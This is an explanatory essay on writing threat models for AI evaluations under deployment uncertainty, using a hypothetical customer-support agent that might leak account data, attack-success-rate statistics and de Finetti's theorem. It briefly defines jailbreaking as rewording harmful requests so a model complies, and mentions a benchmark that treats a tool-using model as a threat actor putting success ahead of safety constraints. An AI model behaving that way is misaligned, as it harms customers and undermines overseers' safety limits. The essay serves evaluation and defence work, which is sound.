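# How to specify a threat model for an AI evaluation when deployment is uncertain

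## What a threat model is and what evaluators do not know about deployment

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, usually to inform a decision, such as whether to release a language model or let a software agent read customer files. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as assessing a system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints. Choosing that context is hard because the evaluator must decide who is using the system, what they want, what they already know and what the system can access, often before it has had any real users. These choices make up the evaluation's *threat model*, the stated assumptions about who uses or attacks a system, for what purpose, with what access and under what conditions, and what counts as harm.

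Many evaluators never state their assumptions about attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that work on misuse before release routinely leaves these assumptions implicit, inconsistent or ungrounded. A reader who learns that a model refused 98% of attacks then cannot tell which attacks were tested or who was supposed to be making them.

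### Two uses of the term

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model specifies the conditions under which a defence should hold, and it typically consists of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes knowledge, which is what the attacker can see, such as the training data or the model's parameters, from capabilities, which are what the attacker can alter, such as the training examples or the inputs. A thief who wants to copy a model by querying it may only be able to send inputs and read outputs, and a defence against that thief need not hold against an employee who can edit the training set.

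The reason to write down a threat model is to make claims about a defence falsifiable, and this applies even to researchers with no particular attacker in mind. If someone claims that a defence works without naming a threat model, a critic can always imagine an attacker strong enough to break it, and the defender can always reply that this attacker was out of scope. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes such a claim as either impossible or trivially easy to contradict.

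People who work on AI safety tend to use the term differently, to mean a path from the system to a harm in the world. Zhang describes threat modelling as a structured way of working out how a threat turns into harm, and gives examples common among large developers, such as their products helping someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or automate AI research. One threat model from Gekker and colleagues is that AI lifts cybersecurity experts to a level that only states could reach before. They call a concrete instance of a threat model, with a specific target and time-frame, a *risk scenario*. In one of their scenarios, an expert with a personal grudge uses an AI system to write malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor.

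A threat model in security describes someone attacking the AI system, while one in AI safety may describe someone using the system to harm a third party, and sometimes involves no human attacker. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of language models that act through tools, treats the model itself as the threat actor and assumes it acts from a habit of putting efficiency or success ahead of safety constraints, rather than from malice. Harm can also occur without any threat actor. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of actions, distinguishes deliberate manipulation from failures caused by incomplete data or unsuitable objectives.

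The two usages are largely compatible. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which covers the isolated environments in which evaluators run risky systems, describes each threat by listing the actor's goal, knowledge and capability, the path, the boundary that fails, the component under attack, the consequence, and the control meant to stop it. Evaluators need most of that list, because they can't run a test without specifying the attacker or score its result without specifying the harm.

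### A success criterion, a distribution and conditions

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of a threat model. The paper is about jailbreaking, which means rewording a harmful request or changing the system's settings so that a model complies when it should refuse. It defines a probabilistic threat model as having three parts, written (*s*, *D*, *C*).

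- The success criterion *s* takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 if the response is the undesirable behaviour, 0 if not. It stands for the verdict of an ideal expert, which evaluators generally cannot consult.
- The distribution *D* gives the probability of each attack goal, where a goal is a harmful request in its plain form, before any jailbreak.
- The conditions *C* cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, and whatever else governs the attack.

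These three parts fix what the evaluation is trying to measure. Write *L* for the system and *x* for a request that somebody draws at random from *D*. If the attacker gets one try and uses the plain request, the quantity of interest is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*x*); *x*) = 1 ],

the probability that the system misbehaves on a request from *D*. Statisticians call such a quantity an *estimand*: the thing an evaluation is meant to measure, as opposed to the number it happens to obtain. The number it obtains is the *estimate*. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years. That figure is a fact about the people in the trial. The doctor wants to know the three-year survival rate among all the patients to whom the conclusion is supposed to apply, and the 65% is only evidence about it.

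In an AI evaluation, the estimate is usually an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge marks as achieved. The judge, often another language model, stands in for *s*, and a finite list of prompts stands in for *D*. Either can be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and others had written to match the usage policies of large AI providers. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that plainly did not break it. Answers to those two prompts raise the success rate even though they are harmless under the policy.

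A threat model should also state how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time and the attacker can repeat it 392 times, as in a published experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. An evaluator who leaves out the number of tries has not said which of these two probabilities the test was meant to measure. This is one of several reasons why attack success rates from different studies often cannot be compared.

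For questions about deployment the definition has a limit that is easy to overlook. *D* ranges over harmful requests only, so α is the chance that an attack works *given that somebody makes one*. It carries no information about how often anybody does. That takes a *deployment distribution*: how often each kind of request or situation occurs once the system is in use, the harmless ones included. The matching term for the evaluation is the *test distribution*, how often each kind occurs in the test. From the deployment distribution follows the *harm rate*, the share of uses that end in the harm the threat model defines:

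harm rate = (share of attacks × α) + (share of ordinary requests × their rate of harm).

An evaluator can measure α in a laboratory if the attacks there resemble real ones, but the two shares depend on what happens after release. Chouldechova and colleagues say that *D* could be the distribution of harmful prompts in real interactions with a deployed system, and contrast this with lists that dataset developers compile by fairly arbitrary rules. There is a separate dispute over whether a threat model should describe real use, state what the evaluator believes about real use, or simply fix a test condition.

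### What nobody knows before release

Evaluators want their results to carry over to real conditions, a property called *external validity*. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which a network of nine countries and the European Union wrote for third-party evaluators, recommends that a test reflect the conditions of actual use as far as is practical. This is sound advice for a system already in service, but before release no one knows what those conditions will be.

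The first unknown is who the users and attackers will be. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. A guess about any of them can change what is worth testing. Gekker and colleagues consider a decision-maker who worries about software developers attacking critical infrastructure from the inside. Insiders already know the network, so scouting it from outside no longer needs testing, and moving between machines within it becomes the main skill to test. If the attackers turn out to be outsiders, the evaluators will have left out a skill that those attackers need.

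Evaluators also don't know what share of requests will be hostile. The number of attacks in a test suite depends on the evaluator's budget and patience, not on how many attacks will occur in deployment. A company that hosts its own model can examine its traffic after release. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Zhang notes that developers cannot monitor use at all, so the share may never be known.

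Evaluators may also not know which tools the model will have. A model can leak a customer database only if it has access to it. The model's developer often does not decide which tools it gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how outside developers can build a model into their own applications through a programming interface. Even a single tool can change what a test measures. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a task where a model must find a flaw in a piece of code. With internet access, the model may look up a flaw that someone has already published, which tests a different skill. But if evaluators remove internet access, the test no longer resembles the situation of a real attacker, who has it.

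Finally, use changes over time. New customers arrive, and outside developers add features. A company with a closed model can update its filters, cut off an account or shut the service down, so the conditions on release day may change within a month. With open weights, other people copy the model, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. An evaluator is therefore guessing at a series of deployment distributions, and a good match with the first is weak evidence of a match with later ones.

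### A support agent that reads account records

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a customer-support agent that can read account records. The harm is that the agent shows one customer's data to another. Deliberate attempts to cause this succeed 1% of the time, and ordinary requests never cause it. The company expects 100,000 requests in total.

The evaluator does not know how many of the requests will be deliberate attempts. She considers two *deployment scenarios*, or ways the agent may be used, each with its own deployment distribution. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each scenario before seeing any evidence from real use.

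| | Low-attack scenario | High-attack scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are deliberate attempts | 0.01% | 1% |
| Success rate of an attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Harm rate | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected leaks in 100,000 uses | 0.1 | 10 |
| Evaluator's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both columns describe the same agent, with the same training and safeguards. The harm rate differs by a factor of 100 entirely because the people using the agent differ.

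The example also shows why test distributions rarely look like deployment. If the evaluator copied the low-attack scenario faithfully, she would have to send a million requests to see one leak on average, and 999,900 of them would be ordinary requests that never cause one. She needs far fewer requests if she tests only deliberate attempts, measures their success rate, and multiplies it by the share of deployment requests that are attempts. She has to get that share from another source, because every request in the test is hostile by design.

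### Why more tests do not settle it

In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate the 1% success rate, and her estimate would be subject to *sampling error*, the variation that comes from running a limited number of trials. If 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. That implies 0.8 to 1.2 leaks per million requests in the low-attack scenario and 80 to 120 in the high-attack scenario. With a million attempts and the same success rate, the interval shrinks to between 0.98% and 1.02%, and the leak ranges shrink to 0.98 to 1.02 and 98 to 102. The scenarios still differ by a factor of 100, because the evaluator can't learn from her own attempts what share of customers will make one.

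Statistical work on AI testing can help evaluators measure the first kind of uncertainty much more precisely. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for explicit statistical models of test results. *New Report*, the summary of that work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and its confidence intervals are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included. Reporting these estimates is an improvement on reporting a single percentage, but the method does not establish that customers will ask questions like those in the test.

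Scoring errors are another problem that a larger sample doesn't fix. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the success rate a judge reports will on average equal its hit rate times the true success rate α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). If the judge in the support-agent test catches every real leak but also flags 1% of harmless replies, the measured success rate will settle at 1.99%, about double the true rate of 1%. Running a million attempts will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. She can find this error before release by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, but she does not yet have any data for checking the share of hostile customers.

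Evaluators would still be uncertain about deployment even if they eliminated sampling error. Some researchers hope to do this by proving mathematically that a model satisfies certain safety conditions, which would not require trials. Nobody can yet scale such proofs to large models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they still assume that the testing context matches the deployment context.

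## Whether a threat model describes deployment or states the evaluator's beliefs

The evaluator of the support agent might write in her threat model that 1% of requests will be attempts to see another customer's data. Readers can interpret that line in three ways, and what counts as a mistake depends on the interpretation.

On the *descriptive reading*, the line is a claim about customers' behavior. It is right if roughly 1% of requests turn out to be attempts and wrong if the share is 0.01% or 5%, however carefully the evaluator reasoned.

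On the *subjective reading*, a threat model states how uncertain the evaluator is about the customers. Her prior, which gave the low-attack scenario a probability of 0.9 and the high-attack scenario 0.1, would be a better threat model than the single figure. This threat model is wrong if she doesn't believe what she wrote, if her probabilities are inconsistent, or if she refuses to revise them when evidence arrives. It isn't wrong just because the high-attack scenario occurs, since she allowed for that.

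On the *stipulated reading*, the line is an instruction to the testers to make 1% of the requests hostile and see what the agent does. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it can be too vague to follow, the testers can fail to follow it, and it can be poorly suited to the decision the company has to make.

People who evaluate AI systems seldom argue about this openly, but philosophers and statisticians have long had a similar dispute about probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), there are arguably three main concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident someone is in it, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The descriptive reading is closest to the physical concept, and the subjective reading is closest to confidence. The stipulated reading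 has no counterpart among the three, since an evaluator who stipulates a test condition makes no claim about anything outside the test.

The formal definition of a threat model as (*s*, *D*, *C*) leaves open what would make one *D* correct, and Chouldechova and colleagues use more than one standard themselves. Taking *D* from the prompts of real users is only "one case" in which they think it makes sense to compare success rates across kinds of risk. When they criticise another team's prompts, they judge them against the provider's usage policy, which doesn't show how often people send such prompts. The first standard is descriptive and the second is stipulated. The notation is compatible with both, and also with a *D* that states the evaluator's beliefs.

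### The case for describing real use

The argument for the descriptive reading is that people ask for an evaluation because they care what will happen, in this case to customers' data. That depends on how the agent is actually used, since the same agent leaks a hundred times as often in one scenario as in the other. So the evaluator can answer their question only if the threat model describes actual use correctly. If a customer's address leaks, it doesn't help them that the evaluator was sincere or that the agent passed under conditions chosen in advance.

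One objection to treating a threat model as a description of deployment is that no deployment distribution exists before release. The simplest frequency theory of probability has the same problem, because it defines an outcome's probability as the share of actual trials in which it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, even though a coin that is never measured still has a diameter. Similarly, the unreleased agent has received no requests, so the share that are hostile is undefined.

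A threat model can be read as a forecast that becomes true or false once the requests come in, but unlike tomorrow's rain, the requests depend on what the company decides. If the company offers the agent to 500 business clients under contract, the share of hostile requests may be tiny, and if it lets anyone sign up anonymously, the share will probably be higher. If it reads the evaluation and cancels the release, there will be no requests at all. The evaluator therefore has to write the description conditionally, for example "if the company releases the agent to the public, 1% of requests will be hostile". If that release doesn't happen, nobody will be able to observe whether the claim is true.

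Philosophers have proposed different accounts of what would make such claims true. Some identify a probability with the share that would result if the trials went on forever. But no finite set of records logically constrains that limit, and it isn't clear that there is always a fact about what it would be. Others treat probability as a *propensity*, a tendency of the whole physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. On this view, an unreleased agent could have a hostile share in the way that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on a given number before anyone throws it. Critics answer that the word "propensity" explains little about what the property is. Neither proposal helps the evaluator in practice, because she can't measure a tendency or observe an infinite series of trials.

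In practice the evaluator would look at the records of similar systems, so she has to decide which systems count as similar. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether we count him as a man, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor. The support agent is a customer-service bot, a system that can read account records and a product of this particular company, and the hostile share may well differ between those classes. The descriptive reading gives no rule for choosing among them.

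None of this refutes the descriptive reading, which gives people a standard for judging a threat model later. Anyone who corrects a threat model after looking at real traffic is using that standard. But the evaluator can't apply it when she writes the threat model.

### The case for stating beliefs

The subjective reading starts from the fact that the company has to decide before it has data. Whatever it decides, it acts as if it had weighed the scenarios. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who founded the modern theory of degrees of belief in 1926, remarked that every decision is in a sense a bet. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, made this precise in 1954 by proving that if a person's preferences among options meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if maximising expected value under a single set of probabilities.

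Suppose the company would release the agent if it expected fewer than two leaks in the first 100,000 requests. Write *p* for the probability of the high-attack scenario, which brings ten leaks on average, against 0.1 in the low-attack scenario. The expected number of leaks is

10*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*),

which stays below two as long as *p* is below about 19%. A company that goes ahead under this rule is acting as if the high-attack scenario had a probability under 19%, even if nobody ever wrote a probability down. Writing it down at least lets other people dispute it.

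Some statisticians hope to avoid such beliefs by relying on procedures with a guaranteed long-run error rate. *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951) shows that this guarantee doesn't limit the share of accepted items that are defective. It describes a hypothetical inspector who receives only defective goods and accepts every hundredth item. He errs in only 1% of his decisions, yet everything he accepts is defective. A company deciding whether to release a particular agent wants to know how likely that release is to be a mistake, and to estimate this it needs some belief about how often the agents it evaluates are unsafe.

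The subjective reading also makes it easier to account for how use depends on the release decision. The evaluator can hold one belief about use after a public release and another about use after a restricted one, and neither belief requires a fact about a release that never happens. However, she has to watch for cases where stating a belief changes what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bets heavily on sleeping well and then lies awake because of the bet. Similarly, publishing a threat model that names a weakness could lead people to try to exploit it.

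Beliefs have to be consistent with each other. The standard argument for this uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose the evaluator is sure that one of the two scenarios will occur, but gives the low-attack scenario 85% and the high-attack scenario 10%. She should think 85 pence a fair price for a bet that pays £1 in the low-attack scenario, and 10 pence a fair price for the same bet on the high-attack scenario. If she sells both, she collects 95 pence and owes £1 whichever scenario occurs. If her probabilities obeyed the usual rules, no set of bets at prices she thought fair could guarantee her a loss.

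### An evaluator with convenient beliefs

Consistency rules out very little, though, and evaluators often have an interest in the result. Suppose the evaluator believes the high-attack scenario has a probability of 30%. The expected number of leaks is then about 3.1, and the company's rule forbids the release. If she writes 15% instead, the expected number falls to about 1.6 and the release goes ahead. Both priors are consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an extreme subjectivist lacks an "analogue of truth", something that separates good probabilities from absurd ones.

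If she treats every possible hostile share from 0 to 100% as equally likely in order to look impartial, she is still stating an opinion as specific as any other. De Finetti objected to this kind of choice in general. Not knowing the temperature, he wrote, isn't the same as believing it is zero degrees, and "zero" means something different in Celsius and Fahrenheit. For the support agent, a uniform prior is also implausible, because it implies that on average half of all requests will be attempts to steal data, which would mean 50,000 attempts and 500 leaks in the first 100,000 requests.

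Ramsey gave a better answer. He considered someone who habitually judges toadstools unwholesome because they are yellow. He said this person's best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. Later philosophers developed this into a standard called *calibration*, which requires that events someone announces as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

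This standard can reveal a biased evaluator if she has a track record. Suppose she gave the high-attack scenario a 10% probability for each of 20 releases, and six turned out to be high-attack. If her probabilities were right and the releases were independent, six or more high-attack releases would occur only about 1% of the time. Either she was very unlucky or she has been choosing convenient numbers, perhaps without noticing.

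Calibration is a limited check on an evaluator's beliefs. One release can't establish whether a 10% forecast was good, and an evaluator of a new kind of system may have no earlier forecasts that resemble the current one. Calibration is also necessary for good beliefs but not sufficient. If one release in ten is high-attack, a forecaster who writes 10% for every product will be calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish a bank's agent from a recipe bot. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same asymmetry in testing sets of distributions, which express uncertainty as a range of candidates. Failing the test is evidence that the range misses the true distribution, but passing it doesn't prove that the range contains it.

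A second way to discourage convenient beliefs is to penalize inaccurate probabilities. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone minimizes her expected penalty by announcing exactly what she believes. The evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and about 0.23 if she says 15%. But the difference is small, and a company with a product launch at stake might readily accept it, so the penalty has to be large compared with what the evaluator gains from a favourable answer.

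The company can also look for a decision that doesn't depend on whose beliefs are right. De Finetti thought this was often possible, and proposed a theory of "multisubjective" decisions, rules that people with conflicting priors can all accept. If a stricter identity check cut the success rate of attempts from 1% to 0.1%, even the high-attack scenario would cause only one leak on average. An optimist and a pessimist could then both approve the release under the company's rule, and the evaluator would gain nothing by misreporting her prior.

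Calibration is the most important of these replies, but it partly supports the descriptive reading. An evaluator who accepts it agrees that her beliefs should be judged by what happens in deployment, even though she can't see that yet.

### The case for choosing a test condition

Someone who finds both readings too speculative can drop the claim about deployment. Nuclear security works partly this way. A regulator draws up a *design basis threat*, a description of the adversaries that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, including their training, their weapons and whether an employee is helping them. The operator designs its defences against that description, and the regulator can test them with mock attacks. Nobody has to claim that attackers will arrive with exactly this equipment, or say how often. The design basis threat determines who must be ready for which attacks, which a forecast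 alone can't do. For example, American rules don't require the operator of a power plant to defend it against an enemy state, even though such an attack is possible, because that is the government's job.

Research on adversarial robustness, which studies whether small malicious changes to an input make a model fail, uses a simpler stipulation. In work on image classifiers, the attacker may often change each colour value in a picture by no more than a fixed limit ε. If *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the altered one, the rule is

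|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*.

Researchers commonly limit attacks on small photographs to changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers have no reason to respect this limit, and someone who wants a self-driving car to misread a road sign can put a sticker on it. Researchers use the limit because it lets different laboratories test their defences against the same attacker.

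The strongest argument for stipulating a distribution of requests is that it lets evaluators compare systems. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that evaluators rarely make prompts equally difficult across different kinds of risk, so a model may get easy prompts about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. A difference in its scores may then come entirely from the prompts. If evaluators run two systems on the same fixed distribution, the distribution can't explain a difference in their scores, whether or not anyone can predict deployment.

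A stipulated condition may be irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a precise definition can be worthless by imagining an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". An evaluator can pick a pointless distribution of requests just as precisely. The support agent might resist 10,000 attacks written in Latin, and that result would be accurate and repeatable but would not matter to the company's customers.

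The usual reply is that the evaluator should state a *linking assumption*, a reason why behaviour in the test is evidence about behaviour in deployment. For a design basis threat, the reason might be that guards who can stop a strong team can probably stop a weak one. For a perturbation limit, it might be that almost any attacker can make tiny changes, so a model that fails under the limit is vulnerable, though a model that passes could still fail against an attack outside the limit, such as a sticker. These are good reasons, but they are beliefs about real attackers. Regulators also start a design basis threat from an assessment of who might attack and with what, and then decide how much of that the operator should have to handle.

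If a threat model stipulates a condition, the evaluator's views about deployment belong in the reasons for choosing that condition, not in the threat model itself. Stipulating doesn't stop an interested party from cheating, because a company that sets its own test can choose one it already knows it will pass. In nuclear security the regulator makes the choice, but an outside body could equally well set the priors for a threat model that states beliefs. One clear advantage of stipulating is that "The agent gave way to 1% of attempts of this kind" can be an accurate report whatever customers later do, so people who disagree completely about deployment can all accept it.

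### De Finetti's theorem

The descriptive reading takes the distribution to be a feature of the world, while the subjective reading takes it to be a statement of the evaluator's beliefs. De Finetti, a firm subjectivist known for the slogan "Probability does not exist", proved a theorem that removes most of the practical difference between the two readings.

An evaluator naturally says that the probability of a hostile request is unknown. But if a probability is just her own degree of belief, it is hard to see how it could be unknown to her. According to the chapter *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and De Finetti's Representation Theorem*, de Finetti put forward his representation theorem to solve this problem, which arose from his own subjectivism.

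The theorem rests on a condition called *exchangeability*. The evaluator's beliefs about a series of requests are exchangeable if the order makes no difference to her. If 1 stands for a hostile request and 0 for an ordinary one, she gives the sequences 011, 101 and 110 the same probability, and likewise for longer sequences. This condition is weaker than independence because it allows her to learn from earlier requests. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with marbles: if draws were independent, a hundred red ones in a row would give you no information about the next.

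Poirier illustrates the idea with an urn. Suppose it starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The probabilities of drawing two reds and a black, in each possible order, are:

- red, red, black: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- red, black, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- black, red, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

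The order doesn't matter, even though the contents of the urn change with every draw and there is no fixed proportion of red balls to discover. Now suppose a bent coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of two heads and a tail in a given order is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over those values, which is also 1/12. The two set-ups agree on every other sequence too, so a person who saw only the results could never tell which set-up produced them.

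De Finetti proved that the urn isn't a special case. Take any exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of 0s and 1s. There is always some spread of belief *F* over an unknown θ such that a particular sequence of *N* results, *s* of them 1s, has the probability

P(sequence) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ˢ d*F*(θ).

The evaluator's probability for the sequence is what she would get by assuming a coin of unknown bias, calculating the sequence's probability for each possible bias, and averaging the results, weighted by how plausible she finds each bias. This follows from her indifference to order, so she doesn't have to assume the coin. θ represents the long-run share of 1s.

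So an evaluator who thinks the order of uses doesn't matter reasons as if there were one true hostile share that she doesn't know. Her two scenarios are a simple example of *F*, with probability 0.9 on a share of 0.01% and 0.1 on a share of 1%. Before release, her probability that the first request is hostile is about 0.11%. If it turns out to be hostile, her probability for the high-attack scenario rises from 10% to 92%, and her probability that the second request is also hostile rises to about 0.92%. Someone who holds the descriptive reading and starts with the same uncertainty would do the same calculations, but would describe them as learning about the real customers.

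The result also holds when there are more kinds of request than hostile and ordinary. An evaluator who thinks the order of requests doesn't matter reasons as if there were a single unknown distribution over all the kinds, which is what the descriptive reading means by a deployment distribution. In a 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*, de Finetti described the result as a bridge between his approach and the older one.

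Experience can also bring evaluators' beliefs closer together. Two evaluators who accept exchangeability can disagree only about *F*, and de Finetti noted that under mild conditions such disagreements shrink as experience grows. Suppose the evaluator gives the high-attack scenario a probability of 10% and a more trusting colleague gives it 1%. If the first two requests are both hostile, the evaluator's probability rises to 99.9% and the colleague's to 99.0%.

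The agreement is about how to reason, and people can still disagree about what exists. Poirier stresses that the theorem commits someone to a long-run share in her own picture of the world, which reality need not match. Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, concedes in a comment that the theorem doesn't refute those who believe in real chances. It shows only that an evaluator with exchangeable beliefs can do without them. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, would rather treat each interpretation as having its own subject matter, whereas de Finetti held that they are different approaches to the same problem. Both views have some merit for threat models. A statement about customers differs from a statement about an evaluator's confidence, and one can be wrong while the other is right. But as long as her beliefs are exchangeable, she can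 write her threat model in terms of either and get the same predictions.

### When the order of uses matters

Exchangeability is a strong assumption to make about a real product. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs should have this symmetry, and an evaluator will often have concrete reasons to reject it.

An evaluator may be unable to reason as if one fixed share of requests were hostile throughout deployment, because she may have beliefs about when hostile requests will arrive. Writing 1 for a hostile request and 0 for an ordinary one, the sequences 00001111 and 01010101 contain the same number of hostile requests. If she expects somebody to publish a working attack a few weeks after release, she should find the first sequence far more likely. She should expect a similar pattern if attackers adapt to the agent's defences.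 Sometimes a weaker symmetry still holds, in which the probability she assigns to a sequence depends only on its first request and on how often each kind of request follows an ordinary one or a hostile one. Provided the sequence keeps returning to its starting state, she can then reason as if there were two unknown quantities, the chance of a hostile request after an ordinary one and the chance after a hostile one.

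Another reason is that users differ. In Poirier's example of a job-training programme, a researcher may be willing to treat participants as interchangeable within each sex but not across the whole group. The support agent's evaluator might feel the same way about business clients and anonymous users. She would then reason as if each group had its own unknown hostile share, and would have to say how the two shares are related. She may be certain that the anonymous share is higher, or think that she can learn nothing about one group from the other's records. She also has to estimate how many requests each group will send, since a change in the mix changes the overall harm rate even if neither group changes its behaviour.

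The theorem also assumes an endless series, but every deployment ends. For yes-or-no outcomes, this matters little if the requests are a small part of a longer exchangeable series. If *K* requests belong to a series of *N*, treating them as tosses of a coin with unknown bias misstates the probability of any event by at most 2*K*/*N*. For the first 1,000 of 100,000 requests, that is at most two percentage points. This bound is tight enough for common events but far too loose for an event as rare as a leak in the low-attack scenario.

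The most serious failure is that the evaluator has no reason to regard her test requests as interchangeable with the requests in deployment. She wrote the test requests or picked them from a list, whereas strangers will write the ones in deployment. The theorem therefore does not justify treating the mix of requests in her test as evidence about the mix in deployment.

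## Writing down the harm, the users and attackers, and the test conditions

Lines in a written threat model can be facts, beliefs or choices, and labelling each one lets readers know how to dispute it. The support agent's ability to open any customer's record is a fact, which the evaluator can confirm by looking at how the company set the agent up. Her estimate of the share of hostile requests is a belief, and the number of hostile messages her testers will send is a choice. A reader who doubts a fact can check it, but one who disagrees with a choice has to argue that a different test would serve the company better.

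Gekker and colleagues set out a procedure for writing such a document. The evaluator starts with the decision the results will inform, then describes the threat and concrete risk scenarios, works out which capabilities those scenarios require, and sets the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. In their cyber example, the threat is that software developers might attack critical infrastructure, and the decision is whether to allow an AI system to be deployed.

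### The decision and the harm

The evaluator needs to know who will use the result and how. A score that triggers an automatic verdict has to be much cleaner than one that experts will interpret. In the cyber example, experts analyse the results, and the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and her own jurisdiction. These limits are choices that save work. For example, if her jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody has to write a nuclear scenario.

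The company is deciding whether to release the support agent to the public. Its managers, rather than the evaluator, are responsible for choosing the rule of fewer than two expected leaks in the first 100,000 requests.

She then has to define the harm precisely enough that two testers reading the same reply would agree on whether it occurred. "The agent shows one customer's data to another" is too vague, because testers could disagree about whether it covers confirming an address that an attacker guessed, or telling an attacker whether a certain person has an account. She therefore counts a reply as a leak if it gives or confirms any detail from another customer's record.

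To recognise leaks, she fills a test database with invented customers whose addresses and phone numbers appear nowhere else, and a program searches the agent's replies for those details. The program would miss a reply like "yes, that's the right street", so a person also reads a sample. Once she has chosen what counts as a leak, the sample helps her estimate how often the program misses one.

She also has to decide how far an attack must get before it counts. Wang and colleagues want researchers to report the furthest consequence they have demonstrated. In their field, an attack can change a robot's prediction of the next camera image without changing what the robot does. Similarly, the support agent might open the wrong record and then decline to repeat what is in it. The evaluator logs these near misses separately and counts only the replies that reach the customer.

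### The actors and what they can do

Limiting the cyber example to insiders is a choice of scope, though the decision-maker would presumably justify it by saying who they believe is most dangerous.

Wang and colleagues describe an attacker along six dimensions:

- the objective
- the phase of the system's life in which the attacker acts, such as training, use or a later update
- the parts of the system the attacker can reach
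- what the attacker knows about the system and its defences
- capability and budget, such as the number of queries or the size of a permitted change
- persistence and adaptivity, which cover whether the attacker changes strategy and whether the effect survives an update

Zhang's six attributes, which include technical skill, organisation, money and time, describe the attacker, whereas most of Wang and colleagues' dimensions describe the attacker's contact with the system. An evaluator needs both. A tester can't work out how many messages to send from "a well-funded criminal group", and the company can't tell from "10,000 queries without sight of the agent's instructions" whether such an attacker exists. Someone has to translate the first kind of description into the second, and the resulting test setting reflects that person's beliefs about the attacker, even when it looks like a purely technical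 choice.

It is easy to leave an attacker's ability to adapt out of a threat model. Wang and colleagues argue that testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence can't support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep adjusting. A tester who works through a prepared list of messages is a fixed attacker, so the evaluator lets her testers read each reply and rewrite the next message.

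The budget has to use the same unit as the estimate of hostile use. She estimated the hostile share per message. Suppose each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of success, but the testers score whole conversations of ten hostile messages. The chance of at least one success in a conversation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If she multiplied that figure by the expected number of hostile messages, she would overstate the leaks almost tenfold.

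Most users aren't attackers, and the threat model has to cover them as well. For failures without an attacker, Wang and colleagues ask for a parallel description of the operating conditions, including the training and test distributions, how much the environment varies, the model version and how severe the consequences could be. For the support agent, these conditions include how many customers share a name and how often people mistype an account number. An agent that copes with typing errors may still be fooled by someone trying to deceive it.

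### Safeguards, capability and threshold

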